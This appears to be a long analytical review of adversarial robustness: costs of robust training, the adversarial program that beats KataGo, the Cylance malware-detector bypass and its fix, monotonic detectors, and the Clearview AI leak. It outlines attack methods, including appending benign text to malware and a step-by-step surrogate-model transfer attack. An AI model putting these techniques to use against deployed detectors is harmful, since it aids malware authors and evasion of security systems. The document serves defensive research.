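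Measured robustness can vary considerably with the attack used. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), a CIFAR-10 model had 51.31% accuracy against 50 steps of projected gradient descent but only 42.43% against AutoAttack.

A fixed test has a weakness, because researchers can adapt their defences to it. RobustBench excludes some kinds of defence that merely interfere with gradients, and its organisers invite adaptive attacks that do better than AutoAttack. They note that such attacks take a lot of time and cannot be standardised. AI agents may reduce the time needed. In *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), agents working on their own cut the accuracy of some image defences from above 90% to almost zero and had no effect on others. Agents have improved greatly since then, so defenders should now expect adaptive attacks even from people who could not design one themselves.

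### The limits of scale

Bigger models and more data have produced most of the recent progress. To find out how far this could go, Bartoldson and colleagues ran more than 200 training runs on CIFAR-10, using networks of 6 million to 316 million parameters and up to 100 million artificial images from image generators. They then fitted the results to a formula of this kind:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

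Here L is the loss, measured partly on attacked images, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training images (in the previous section, D was the training cost). The other letters are constants that the researchers estimated from their runs, though B and E also depend on how realistic the artificial images were. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but E does not.

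With perfectly realistic images, the formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. That is hundreds of millions of times the computation used for the paper's 73.71% model. Such a long extrapolation could easily be wrong about the exact ceiling, but it would have to be wrong by an enormous factor for scale alone to be practical.

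Some of the remaining error may come from flawed test images. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 classified the 2,629 altered test images that had fooled the best model. The people got about 64% of them right. If they classified all the other test images correctly, their accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. The team judged 727 of the altered images invalid because the attack had made the object unrecognisable or turned it into a convincing picture of something else. Without those images, the model's robust accuracy rises to 79.49% and human accuracy to 96.46%.

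The study was very small, its participants were hardly neutral, and the attack was aimed at the model rather than at them. Still, it shows that an 8/255 limit does not always preserve a picture's content. The model also got 1,902 images wrong that the team considered recognisable, so most of its failures were real.

Later work gives reasons for caution about both the scores and the human comparison. *Rethinking RobustBench*, by Pan, Tang and colleagues, investigated whether artificial training images that closely resemble the test images have inflated recent models' scores. If they have, those models will do worse on a company's own pictures. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) used four robust ImageNet models to generate images, also evaluated 17 others, and concluded that a model can resist attacks without categorising images as people do.

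### The cost in computation and accuracy

Raff and colleagues put the computing cost of robust training at 100 to more than 1,000 times that of normal training. Bartoldson and colleagues measured about nine times as much per training step. They counted in forward passes, where one pass is the work of running the network once on an image. A normal step costs about three, one to get the output and two to work out how to adjust the parameters. Their robust step costs 27:

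- 20 for ten attack steps, each of which runs the network and computes a gradient for the image;
- 1 for the output on the unaltered image, which the attack uses for comparison;
- 6 for computing the final loss on both versions of the image and adjusting the parameters.

Wang and colleagues cite a similar range of 3 to 30 times and found ways to reduce it. Doing most of the training on images shrunk to half their width and height cut computation by 75% and lowered robust accuracy by 2 points. Using one attack step instead of three during that stage halved the remaining computation, with no further loss of robust accuracy.

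The higher estimate makes more sense for models that set records. A normal CIFAR-10 model might go through its 50,000 training images 200 times, which is 10 million images in all. Bartoldson and colleagues' best model used 500 million. At nine times the computation per image, its training would take 450 times as much computation, before allowing for a larger network. Raff and colleagues' range is therefore plausible for the most robust model anyone can build, but much too high for adding robust training to an existing model of the same size.

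Companies can save more by accepting slightly less robustness. Bartoldson and colleagues also trained a network with 79 million parameters that reached 71.59%, about 2 points below their best. Companies could also download one of the more than 80 robust models on RobustBench, which would spare them most of the training. But attackers can download the same models and use them as surrogates.

Cutting the number of attack steps too far is risky. *Catastrophic Overfitting* tested the one-step method with a random starting point, the low-compute method from the previous section. A model trained for changes of up to 2/255 had 71.47% robust accuracy. At 12/255 it had 0.00%, although it still classified 61.65% of unaltered images correctly. The plain one-step method failed in the same way, as it had for Mądry and colleagues, but kept 80.23% ordinary accuracy. A company that checked only ordinary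 accuracy would not notice that its robust training had failed.

Preparing for larger changes also costs more accuracy. With the best one-step method in the same paper, the results on CIFAR-10 were:

| Largest change in training and testing | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 89.02% | 76.14% |
| 8/255 | 79.81% | 42.43% |
| 12/255 | 71.12% | 32.13% |

The loss of accuracy also depends on the task. It averages 7.6 points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100, which has images of the same size as CIFAR-10 but in 100 categories instead of ten. On CIFAR-100, the most robust model in Bunzel's comparison classifies 75.13% of unaltered images and 44.78% of attacked ones correctly.

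Larger robust models lose less accuracy. Wang and colleagues' 83.9% is higher than the 82.6% median of the normal ImageNet models that Bunzel lists, though well below the best, at 91.0%. Robust training probably still lowered their model's accuracy, because a normal model with a billion parameters and a billion training images would probably have done better. In the break-even formula, the loss is the difference in accuracy between the robust model and the best normal model that the same budget could have produced.

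### Changes the model did not train on

All these results are for attacks that obey the limit used in training. Wang and colleagues tested other kinds of change on ImageNet models that had trained only against small changes to every pixel value. One test limited the overall distance between the original and altered images (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) to 2. Another limited the sum of the absolute changes to 75, with each value on a scale from 0 to 1.

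The second test lets the attacker make drastic changes in a few places. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and changing each by 4/255 gives a total change of about 2,361. The second test limits the total to 75, about 3% of that, but the attacker can use all of it to change 75 values, moving each from one end of the scale to the other.

| Robust ImageNet model | Small changes everywhere (trained on) | Limited overall distance | Limited sum of changes |
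|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B, 88 million parameters | 56.2% | 47.9% | 23.9% |
| ConvNeXt-L with a modified first stage, 198 million | 59.4% | 56.2% | 33.8% |
| Wang and colleagues' largest, about 1 billion | 71.0% | 70.4% | 46.7% |

The middle model comes from *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023). Protection carries over partly to limits a model wasn't trained on, and more so in larger models. The largest model does almost as well under the distance limit as under the limit it was trained on, but it loses 24 points when the attacker can concentrate the changes.

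These tests are still fairly mild, because all three limits keep the altered image close to the original by some mathematical measure. The altered images on the phishing pages described earlier could exceed all three limits. A defender should therefore work out which changes real attackers can make and train on those, as developers of malware detectors have tried to do. A high rank on an image leaderboard is weak evidence of robustness to attacks that the leaderboard does not include.

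### The attack on KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board and capture groups of stones by surrounding them. KataGo is the strongest open-source Go program, and anyone can download its network. It learned by playing against itself and plays far better than any human. To choose a move, it uses the network to evaluate thousands of possible continuations, and it generally plays better when it examines more positions.

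In 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and others trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. It played repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. To plan ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. This was a grey-box attack because it did not use the network's parameters to compute gradients, although the attackers could have had white-box access.

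The adversary won 97% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, and 72% when KataGo examined ten million. Training the adversary took about 10% of the computation used to train KataGo. Amateurs beat the adversary easily, but it wins against KataGo by getting the program to build a ring of stones around a small enemy group. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the group inside, but it does not detect the danger until too late. Several other leading Go programs have the same weakness.

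Go looks like an easy place to fix such a problem. The program already plays far better than people, the attacker can only make legal moves, and playing robustly need not conflict with playing well. Beginners can learn to avoid the trap after a short explanation. Tseng, McLean and colleagues therefore tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), training new adversaries against each.

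### Three defences for Go programs

**Training on known traps.** From December 2022, KataGo's developer started a small share of KataGo's practice games from hand-written positions containing the ring trap, and added more as online players found new versions. KataGo learned to beat the original adversary. Tseng and colleagues then trained adversaries that beat it with larger, differently shaped rings. The team also found a new trick in which KataGo gives away two stones and then cannot recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. The developer added examples of these attacks to the training, but another adversary beat the updated version.

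Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against an adversary, trained the adversary to beat the improved KataGo, and continued for nine rounds. This is the closest equivalent in Go to robust training for images. The final version beat every adversary it had trained against, but often lost to adversaries trained afterwards. It also lost 66% of its games against the original KataGo, so it had become weaker at ordinary Go, even though nothing in the game requires a trade-off between robustness and strength.

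KataGo's network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, which might explain why it misevaluates large rings of stones. Tseng and colleagues trained a new program using a vision transformer, which can compare distant parts of the board directly. The program reached the level of top human players but could still be beaten with the same trap.

| Defence | Positions examined per move | New adversary's win rate | Adversary's training computation, as a share of the defended program's |
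|---|---|---|---|
| Known traps, December 2023 | 512 | 91% (two-stone trick) | 6% |
| Known traps, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Known traps, May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Known traps, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The last percentage is so high because the transformer program had little training and the adversary's total includes the training of the original adversary it started from.

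The defences did make attacks harder. The adversary that won 81% of games against the nine-round version won only 4% when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move. Training that adversary took the equivalent of 1,401 days on a single graphics processor. The expense might deter an attacker, but a human expert reproduced several of the attacks by hand, so one well-funded attacker could find a weakness that many others then exploit.

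KataGo's training on known traps is very similar to red-teaming followed by retraining. People found and reported failures, and the developer added them to the training data. This worked against each known attack and took few resources, but it did not teach the program the general rule that a ring of stones can be captured. If a company retrains its model on the failures its red team finds, it should test the result with new attacks, since passing the old ones is very weak evidence of robustness.

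The nine-round defence failed for a more practical reason. In robust training for images, finding a new attack takes a few gradient steps, so a model trains on millions of them. In Go, each new attack required training a whole program, and the attacks took 18 times as much computation as the defence. KataGo trained against only a handful of opponents, all of which used some form of the ring trap. Tseng and colleagues think that ways of generating varied attacks with less computation might eventually make the method work.

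Testing takes a lot of work for the same reason. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026), researchers trained six defended programs that act step by step, as a Go player does, and tested them against attackers trained with 432 different settings. The settings that produced the strongest attackers against one defence were mostly different from those that worked best against another. A new defence can therefore look stronger than it is when researchers test it with an attack that beat a different defence.

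Tseng and colleagues also suggest updating the defended program while attackers are still learning to beat it, because the attack relies on practising against a copy that does not change. A company can do this with a model on its own servers, but once it has shipped the model to customers, attackers can practise on the same copy until the next update.

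## CylancePROTECT: a malware detector extracted from the customer's computer

The programs that beat KataGo learned by practising against a fixed copy of it. Anyone who installed the antivirus product CylancePROTECT similarly got a fixed copy of its malware detector, because the detector ran on the customer's computer. Raff and colleagues base one of their two conditions for robust training on this case.

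### How researchers fooled the detector

Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) describes how researchers at the Australian security firm extracted the model from the product and studied it. They had long experience bypassing antivirus software, but said they were not experts in machine learning. The detector converted each Windows program into about 7,000 features, such as its date stamp, the number of sections in the file and the text it contained. A neural network combined these into a score, from −1,000 for the most malicious programs to +1,000 for the most harmless. The vendor's scoring code was on the same computer as the model, so the researchers could privately score as many files as they liked.

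Most features would have been hard to change without breaking the program. Text was easier, because a program normally runs just as well with unused text attached. The researchers got a clue about which text to add from a list of exceptions that could override the network's classification for a few dozen families of programs, including a popular online game. They guessed that Cylance had also retrained the network to accept the game, which might have left it biased towards the game's text. When they added this text to a well-known hacking tool, the tool's score rose from −852 to 999.

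Raff and colleagues describe the attack slightly inaccurately, as copying text from the exception list into malicious files. The researchers who developed the attack considered imitating a program on the list, but gave up because they would have had to match thousands of features. The weakness was in the main network, so deleting the list would not have fixed it.

The researchers could have computed gradients but never did. White-box access helped them because they could see which features the model used and test their guesses. A robust-accuracy score based on small changes to every feature would have been a poor measure of the model's vulnerability to this attack, which made a large change to one kind of feature.

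The success rate is in dispute. Skylight Cyber reported that the method worked on all ten programs from a published list of the most common malware of May 2019, and on 88.54% of a sample of 384 when the researchers added the text several times. Cylance reported that it worked only 50% of the time in its own tests. Even a 50% success rate is enough for an attacker who can test files in private.

According to SecurityWeek's *BlackBerry Cylance Downplays, Patches Antivirus Bypass*, the company also denied that the method was universal, saying that it got past only one of the product's components, and only in certain circumstances. But Skylight Cyber had run some of the altered files on machines protected by the product, and no other component stopped them.

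### Cylance's fix

Skylight Cyber published its findings on 18 July 2019 without giving Cylance time to prepare, and Cylance had a patch ready three days later. The best independent account of the patch is the CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019). The center, at Carnegie Mellon University, publishes warnings about software flaws. Cylance told it that the fix had three parts:

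- checks in the parser, the code that reads a file and extracts its features, to catch tampering before it affects the score;
- a stronger model that detects when some features carry too much weight;
- the removal of the features that were easiest to tamper with.

None of these is clearly robust training. The parser checks do not change the model, and removing features requires no adversarial examples. Cylance may have strengthened the model by training it on altered files, but did not say so. Raff and colleagues count robust machine learning as part of the fix, which is accurate only if that term includes changes to the model's design.

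The CERT Coordination Center expected the patch to block the text Skylight Cyber had used, but thought the remaining features "almost certainly" left attackers enough room to evade the detector. It based this on attacks against face recognition and self-driving cars, and knew of no public evidence on whether the strict format of program files would make attacks harder. Fleshman, Raff and colleagues had in fact published some evidence in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018). By adding an unused section to each file, they had fooled a neural malware detector with 95.4% of the malicious programs they tried.

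There is little public evidence on how well the patch worked. In September 2019, Skylight Cyber reported that its method still worked against the home edition. Cylance said it had fixed the business edition, but the researchers could not check this.

The center advised customers to add other layers of protection, such as scanning downloads at the email server or web proxy. It told developers to keep using signatures and hand-written rules alongside machine learning, and to test their models with public attack tools. Apart from the changes to the model, the fix and the advice were what a red team would recommend.

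### Alternatives to robust training

Raff and colleagues call robust methods one of the only viable options for Cylance, even though they expect malware authors in general to find packing easier than attacking a model. The Skylight Cyber researchers had found that attacking the model was easier for this product. In their experience, getting past a particular product took skill and separate work for each malicious program, and packing caused compatibility problems, whereas the game's text worked on almost any program.

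A vendor can also keep the model off customers' computers. Microsoft runs much of the machine learning in its Defender antivirus on its own servers, so an attacker who wants to test a malicious file against those models must send it to Microsoft, which can watch and respond. Models on a server cannot help a computer that is offline. Hiding a model is also pointless if it is already public, like the file-type classifier in Google's malware pipeline.

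Raff and colleagues are right that the model should be hard to fool if it has to run on the customer's computer. A simple restriction on the model's weights can stop an attacker who only adds things to a file, without any training on adversarial examples.

### Models that ignore signs of innocence

In the linear classifier described earlier, some weights were positive and some negative. Suppose that a malware detector has no negative weights, and flags a program when

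$$w_1x_1+w_2x_2+\dots+w_nx_n \;\ge\; t, \qquad w_i \ge 0 \text{ for every } i$$

Here xᵢ is 1 if the program has feature i and 0 if it does not, wᵢ is the weight of that feature, and t is a threshold. Adding a feature changes an xᵢ from 0 to 1, so the total cannot fall. The detector will therefore still flag a program it already flags, no matter what an attacker adds to it. Models with this property are called monotonic.

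To train such a model, Fleshman and colleagues reset any negative weight to zero after each update. Features typical of harmless programs end up with no weight, so a program passes only if the weights of its suspicious features add up to less than the threshold. The same restriction works in neural networks with suitable layers. It suits malware detection because attackers want malicious programs to look harmless, not the reverse. The method helped much less with images, where an attacker can aim for any wrong category, and projected gradient descent defeated it.

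Fleshman and colleagues tested the idea against an attacker who knew everything about the model and could add unlimited unused content. They mainly tested MalConv, a network that reads a program's raw bytes. Non-negative weights reduced the share of malicious programs that got past it from 95.4% to 0.6%.

In theory the share should have been zero. MalConv pads short files to a fixed length with a special value, and because malicious files in the training data were shorter on average, the network had learned to treat padding as slightly suspicious. Adding content to a file replaced some of this padding, which made the file look less suspicious. Fleshman and colleagues suggested a simple correction, but *Mal2GCN* (2021) cites later studies in which adding content still fooled the non-negative version. The guarantee applies only to changes that add to the features the model receives, and adding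 content to a file may not do that.

The restriction lowered MalConv's accuracy on unaltered files from 94.1% to 89.4%. Nearly all of the loss was missed malware. The share of malware detected fell from 97.2% to 88.8%, while the false alarm rate stayed about the same. The restricted model therefore catches more malware overall if more than about 9% of malicious files contain content added to fool the detector. A non-negative spam filter lost far more accuracy on one collection of emails, falling from 96.5% to 82.6%.

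Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, chose the features more carefully. They assessed how easily an attacker could change each of the 13 categories of feature in an earlier detector. They kept file accesses because attackers can easily change them only in the direction that doesn't harm the defender. An attacker can make a program open extra files, but may break it by removing a file access that it needs. They dropped five categories, including network addresses, that attackers can change at will.

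Incer and colleagues had to reverse some features. A digital signature from a trusted company suggests that a program is harmless, but it is easy to remove and hard to obtain, so they used the absence of each trusted signature as the suspicious feature. This relies on attackers being unable to get a trusted signature, and Microsoft reports that several groups have obtained signing certificates by impersonating real businesses. Microsoft's own monotonic models ignore certificates.

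Incer and colleagues trained on older scans from a collection of 1.1 million programs and tested on newer ones. With about 1% false alarms, the ordinary model detected 74.6% of malware and the monotonic model 61.9%. They then combined the two, flagging any program that either model flagged:

| Model | Malware detected | Harmless programs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonic, with a strict threshold | 55.9% | 0.56% |
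| Ordinary, with a strict threshold | 69.4% | 0.79% |
| Both together | 72.9% | 1.10% |

The pair detects nearly as much unaltered malware as an ordinary model alone. An attacker limited to the changes that Incer and colleagues considered easy can evade the ordinary model, but the monotonic model still catches 55.9% of malware. If the ordinary model misses all altered malware, the pair catches more in total than the ordinary model alone once about 3% of malicious programs contain such changes. Pairing the models is therefore a much better tradeoff than replacing the ordinary one.

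Microsoft adopted the same arrangement in late 2018, running monotonic models beside its ordinary ones. It called them key to preventing the attack that used text from a computer game, and said that one of them was blocking malware its other models would have missed, on about 200,000 devices a month. By the company's own figures, then, the defence was already in large-scale use when Skylight Cyber published its attack.

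An attacker can still evade a monotonic model by removing or disguising suspicious content, for example by packing the program. A defender can respond by running the program in isolation and examining its behaviour. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* applies the monotonic restriction to logs of what a program does, so that extra harmless-looking activity cannot lower the program's score. An attacker would then have to change the malicious behaviour or hide it while the detector is monitoring the program.

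### Robust training on working programs

Other attackers rewrite the program's own code, which calls for robust training in the usual sense. This is harder than with images, where a pixel can be made slightly brighter without changing what the image shows. Changing a byte's value slightly may turn it into a different instruction, and usually breaks the program. In the formula for robust training, the set 𝒮 of allowed changes therefore contains only those that preserve what the program does. A gradient shows which changes would help the attacker, but following it rarely produces a working program.

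*Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers* (Lucas, Pai and colleagues, 2023) uses three attacks that avoid this problem. One adds bytes at the end of the file, another swaps instructions for equivalent ones, and the third moves pieces of code and fills the gaps with instructions that have no effect. The two that rewrite code generate changes known to keep the program working, then use the gradient to choose the ones that make it look more harmless. The attacker has white-box access in all three.

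In earlier work, swapping instructions took an average of 4,424 seconds per program. At that speed, making the roughly 220,000 adversarial examples needed for one pass through the training data would take 31 years. Lucas and colleagues made the code up to 16 times faster, stopped each attack after a few rounds instead of 200, and spread the work over more than 140 parallel processes. A pass then took between one and ten days. They also prepared 126,009 programs for the attacks, compared with 200 in the earlier work, so that the model could not memorise the originals.

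They tested the resulting models on 100 malicious programs that were not in the training data, allowing each code-rewriting attack its full 200 rounds. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Attack | Ordinary model | Trained on random changes of the same kind | Trained on this attack (best result) | Trained on all three attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving code and filling the gaps | 90% | 78% | 5% | 14% |
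| Swapping instructions | 26% | 26% | 6% | 13% |
| Adding bytes at the end | 84% | 79% | 30% | 21% |

Training on random changes hardly helped, as with random noise in images, but training on short attacks protected well against longer ones. Training on a single round of moving code cut that attack's success from 90% to 30%, and training on ten rounds cut it to 9%.

At a threshold that flags 0.1% of harmless programs, the ordinary model detected 96.1% of unaltered malware and the model trained on all three attacks detected 91.2%. When the researchers included stronger attacks in training, with up to 5% added content per file, detection of unaltered malware fell to 17% and attacks by the same method succeeded more often.

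The best result, 5%, is for an attacker who uses the method that the defender trained on. Lucas and colleagues also tested the model trained on all three attacks against a mixture of other changes, such as renaming sections of the file. It classified 49% of these files correctly, compared with 23% for the ordinary model. The tests left out packed programs, which the three attacks cannot handle.

### Reducing the cost

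In *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months*, Lucas, Lin and colleagues (2024) estimated that the earlier method needed between 12 and 463 days of processor time per model, and 174 days for the version trained on all three attacks. Most of that time went into making sure the altered programs still ran. Their method, GreedyBlock-training, omits that step. It sets selected bytes to the values that mislead the current model most, even though the result is no longer a working program. The real attacks exploit a model's over-reliance on a few bytes, which this training teaches it to avoid.

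On average, the new models needed 91% less computation to train than those from the earlier method, and were 54% more robust and 7% more accurate on unaltered files. The best models kept the strongest attack's success rate below 20% while still detecting over 95% of unaltered malware with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Testing had also required a lot of computation, so the researchers used quick measurements, such as how smoothly a model's output changes, to predict which models were worth attacking in full. This reduced the computation needed to find the most robust model by about 50% to 80%.

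Training on broken programs seems to contradict the advice of Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues in *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024). They argue that a defender should train on changes that attackers can really make, and possibly on no others, because training against the wrong changes can lower both accuracy and robustness. Working with the security company Gen Digital, they strengthened a type of model, used in a commercial antivirus product, that reads reports of a program's behaviour. A second program learned by trial and error which permitted changes to a report would fool the model, and the researchers retrained the model on the results. After a few rounds, attack success fell from about 100% to about 0%.

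The two findings are compatible if broken examples help only when they resemble real attacks. GreedyBlock-training imitates the attacks that Lucas and colleagues expected, and they tested it with programs that still worked. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues' near-zero result likewise applies only to the changes on their list.

### White-box and black-box attacks on a changing detector

Malware also changes for reasons unrelated to any particular model. The monotonic detector that Incer and colleagues trained in November 2013 found 61.6% of malware at first, but only 35.8% of the malware in circulation in June 2014. Vendors therefore have to retrain often, and any robustness has to hold after each retraining.

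In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) tested a detector designed for this problem against two attackers in five successive months of 2024. The detector turns each program into an image and adapts every month using older malware and 500 recent labelled files. The white-box attacker ran projected gradient descent on the image. The black-box attacker saw only the model's score and used it to choose code changes that kept the program working.

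| Training | White-box attacks that succeeded (limit 8/255) | Black-box attacks that succeeded | Unaltered malware detected | Hours per monthly update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% | 0.24 |
| Against white-box attacks of up to 2/255 | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% | 0.90 |
| Against white-box attacks of up to 8/255 | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% | 0.90 |
| Against black-box attacks, recent malware only | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% | 0.76 |
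| Against black-box attacks, old and recent malware | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% | 18.40 |

Training against the white-box attack did not reliably protect against the black-box one, and training against the black-box attack did not protect at all against the white-box one. Against the model trained for changes of up to 2/255, attacks within that limit succeeded only 3.2% of the time, but the model failed against larger changes. Training on recent malware altered by the black-box attack barely reduced accuracy and took only about half an hour more per month.

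The gap between 100% and 12.9% overstates how much white-box access helps an attacker. Li and colleagues let the white-box attacker alter the image directly, without checking whether any working program would produce it. They did not test an attacker in Skylight Cyber's position, who held the model but also had to keep the program working. The low black-box figure is also partly due to the detector's design, since the same attack succeeded over 90% of the time against MalConv. A vendor that ships its detector should therefore not rely on either number, and should focus mainly on training with altered programs that still run.

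Li and colleagues suggest running several models, each trained against a different kind of attack, and flagging any program that at least one of them flags. An attacker would then have to fool all of them with the same file. But false alarms would add up, as they did when Incer and colleagues combined two models. To keep the overall false-alarm rate at 1%, the vendor would have to make every model's threshold stricter each time it added one, so each model would miss more malware.

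## Clearview AI: what leaked training data and code give an attacker

Unlike Cylance, which put its model on customers' computers, Clearview AI kept its face search on its own servers. But in April 2020 a security researcher revealed that anyone could get into the company's source code. Raff and colleagues base their other condition for robust training, a theft of data, on this case.

Clearview sells face search to police forces. An officer uploads a photo of someone, and the service looks for other pictures of that person among images that Clearview copied from social media, which numbered about 3 billion in 2020. Face-recognition systems usually find matches with a neural network that turns each face into a list of numbers, called a template, so that pictures of the same person get similar templates. The photos that officers search are not necessarily the ones Clearview used to train the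 network, and a leak could include either set without the other.

### What leaked in April 2020

The fullest account is TechCrunch's *Security lapse exposed Clearview AI source code* (2020). Mossab Hussein, of the Dubai security firm SpiderSilk, found the server that held Clearview's code. It required a password, but a wrong setting let anyone register as a new user. Hussein found:

- source code from which an outsider could build and run Clearview's apps;
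- keys to the company's cloud storage, which held finished apps for computers and phones as well as unreleased test versions;
- access tokens that could have let outsiders read the staff's private messages on Slack;
- about 70,000 videos from a camera in the lobby of a Manhattan apartment building.

Raff and colleagues say that anyone could obtain the training data and code, but TechCrunch mentions no training data. The videos came from a prototype security camera, and Clearview's founder, Hoan Ton-That, said that the company had collected them only for debugging. The claim about training data probably comes from MITRE's catalogue, the source of most of Raff and colleagues' cases. In its entry, MITRE lists the code, keys, apps and videos, then warns that someone "with access to training data" could make the deployed model misclassify anything. The same warning appears in AVID (2023), a database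 of AI vulnerabilities, but neither entry identifies any training data among the leaked files.

Ton-That's account is also doubtful. He said the flaw had exposed no "personally identifiable information, search history or biometric identifiers". The claim about biometric identifiers may be true if he meant templates, but the videos showed residents' faces as they came and went, which most people would call personally identifiable. It is unclear from the published accounts whether the keys also gave access to storage containing training images or the trained network.

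The leak gave at least grey-box access. Hussein reported that the iPhone app worked without a log-in, and took screenshots of it using a photo of Mark Zuckerberg. An outsider could therefore have submitted photos to the service and studied the code behind it. White-box access would also have required the network's parameters.

None of these accounts describes a later attack on the network. Ton-That said an audit of the server had found no other unauthorised access, and that the company had changed the keys. *Case Studies Page*, an early version of MITRE's catalogue, adds that the incident involved no adversarial machine learning. *clearviewai_002*, a test report from the US standards institute NIST, covers an algorithm Clearview submitted in June 2024, so any network from 2020 is probably out of use.

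Tampering may have been a more direct danger. PromptRiskDB's *ClearviewAI Misconfiguration*, which reproduces the steps in MITRE's entry, lists compromised future releases of the apps as the possible harm. Raff and colleagues similarly list the leak under poisoning in their summary of cases. If the account or the keys let an intruder change files, robust training would not have protected against this, because the intruder could have replaced the robust model or the code around it.

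### From stolen data to an attack

A red-team exercise at Microsoft is better evidence of what a thief can do. According to *Case Studies Page*, the red team used a valid account to look for weaknesses in an internal service of Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, and found both the model file and the training data. PromptRiskDB's *Microsoft Azure Service Disruption* describes how the team copied both and used the model to compute adversarial examples offline. The team then sent these to the live service and disrupted it as planned.

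The Azure team had the model. A thief who has only the training data must first build a substitute:

1. Train a surrogate model on the stolen data. Stolen code helps here if it contains the target's architecture and training settings.
2. Run projected gradient descent on the surrogate, starting from the input that the thief wants the target to misclassify.
3. Try the result on a second surrogate, trained from a different random start, to check that it does not depend on the quirks of the first.
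4. Send the result to the target.

In a face search, the loss would measure the distance between templates. A person who wants to avoid recognition would alter a photo to move its template away from those of their other photos, while an impersonator would move the template towards someone else's.

The thief sends nothing to the target until the last step, so the company has no suspicious queries to notice before then. But even if the thief has all the data and code, the surrogate will differ from the target, because training starts from random parameters and uses the images in random order. In Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, attacks computed on a separately trained copy of the robust network reduced its accuracy by 62% as much as attacks computed on the network itself.

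Stolen training data helps an attacker only as far as it improves on public data. In another exercise in *Case Studies Page*, MITRE's red team attacked a commercial face-identification service without stealing its training data. The team trained a surrogate model on open data and used it to design a patch that would work from different views. When the patch was in the picture, the service made the specific mistake the team had chosen. *Case Studies Page* gives no success rate, so stolen data might still have made the attack more reliable.

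### How closely the surrogate must match

Earlier researchers had mostly given the attacker exactly the same training data as the target. Richards and colleagues thought this unrealistic, so they varied how many images and categories the attacker's and target's models shared. Attack success did not rise steadily with the overlap, and the pattern differed between datasets. A company that has lost half of its training data therefore cannot assume that the thief's attacks will work half as well. Richards and colleagues also developed a version of projected gradient descent that simulates a mismatch in categories, which an attacker can use to estimate a minimum success rate in advance.

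Raff and colleagues contrast 33% success for grey-box attacks with 100% for white-box ones, a comparison Richards and colleagues do not make. It may understate the danger of a complete theft, since the grey-box attackers usually lacked some of the target's data. On the other hand, their surrogate always had the same architecture as the target. A thief who took the data but not the code would have to guess the architecture.

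Other experiments suggest that attackers can manage without any of the target's training images. Earlier work had found that attacks aiming for one particular wrong answer remained effective when the surrogate and target models had no training images in common, provided that they shared many categories. *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer When the Source and Target Models Have No Label Space Overlap?* (Inkawhich, 2021) tested such attacks on models that shared no categories either. The attacker first works out which of the surrogate's categories correspond most closely to the target's. To make the target answer "truck", for example, the attacker might push an image towards the surrogate's category for buses. These attacks succeeded in some cases, and they also gave attackers who could query the target a much better starting point.

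Transfer attacks can therefore work without the training images, and can fail even when the attacker has them. Stolen data is much less useful to an attacker than stolen parameters, because an attacker with the parameters doesn't have to guess whether an attack will transfer.

### Robust training against surrogate attacks

*DUMB and DUMBer* (Marchiori, Alecci and colleagues, 2025) tested how well robust training protects a target when the attacker's surrogate does not match it. Each model distinguished bicycles from motorbikes, cats from dogs, or men from women. The surrogate and target could differ in the source of their images (Google or Bing), their architecture (one of three), and their class balance (the share of training images in each category, from 50/50 to 20/80).

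That gives 24 combinations for each task. For each combination, the researchers trained one surrogate and ten targets, one with ordinary training and nine with various kinds of defensive training. They ran about 130,000 tests with 13 attacks. Six of the attacks were simple edits, such as blurring, that need no surrogate.

Protection is the fall in an attack's success rate divided by its original rate. If training cuts success from 60% to 15%, protection is 75%. If success rises from 4% to 5%, protection is −25%. The best method generated fresh attacks during training and gradually made them stronger. Its protection was often above 60% against attacks that had originally succeeded more than 60% of the time, and it reached 96.69% on one group of attacks in the bicycle task.

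However, defensive training made the target easier to fool in 20.53% of tests. Nearly three-quarters of these cases involved attacks that had originally succeeded at most 20% of the time, so the damage was usually small in absolute terms.

Marchiori and colleagues report how the failures were distributed across the different mismatches, but not how often each mismatch led to one. Some mismatches had six times as many tests as others. Allowing for this gives the following approximate failure rates:

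| | Same architecture | Different architecture |
|---|---|---|
| Images from the same source | 11% | 26% |
| Images from different sources | 12% | 24% |

Robust training helped much more when the attacker's model had the same architecture as the target, but whether their training images came from the same source made almost no difference. Marchiori and colleagues think the architecture matters because attacks between matching models succeed more often without robust training. The case for robust training is therefore stronger when a thief has the company's code than when the thief has only its images. The source of the images mattered more in telling men from women, the closest of the three tasks to face recognition, where protection against stronger attacks fell considerably when the sources differed.

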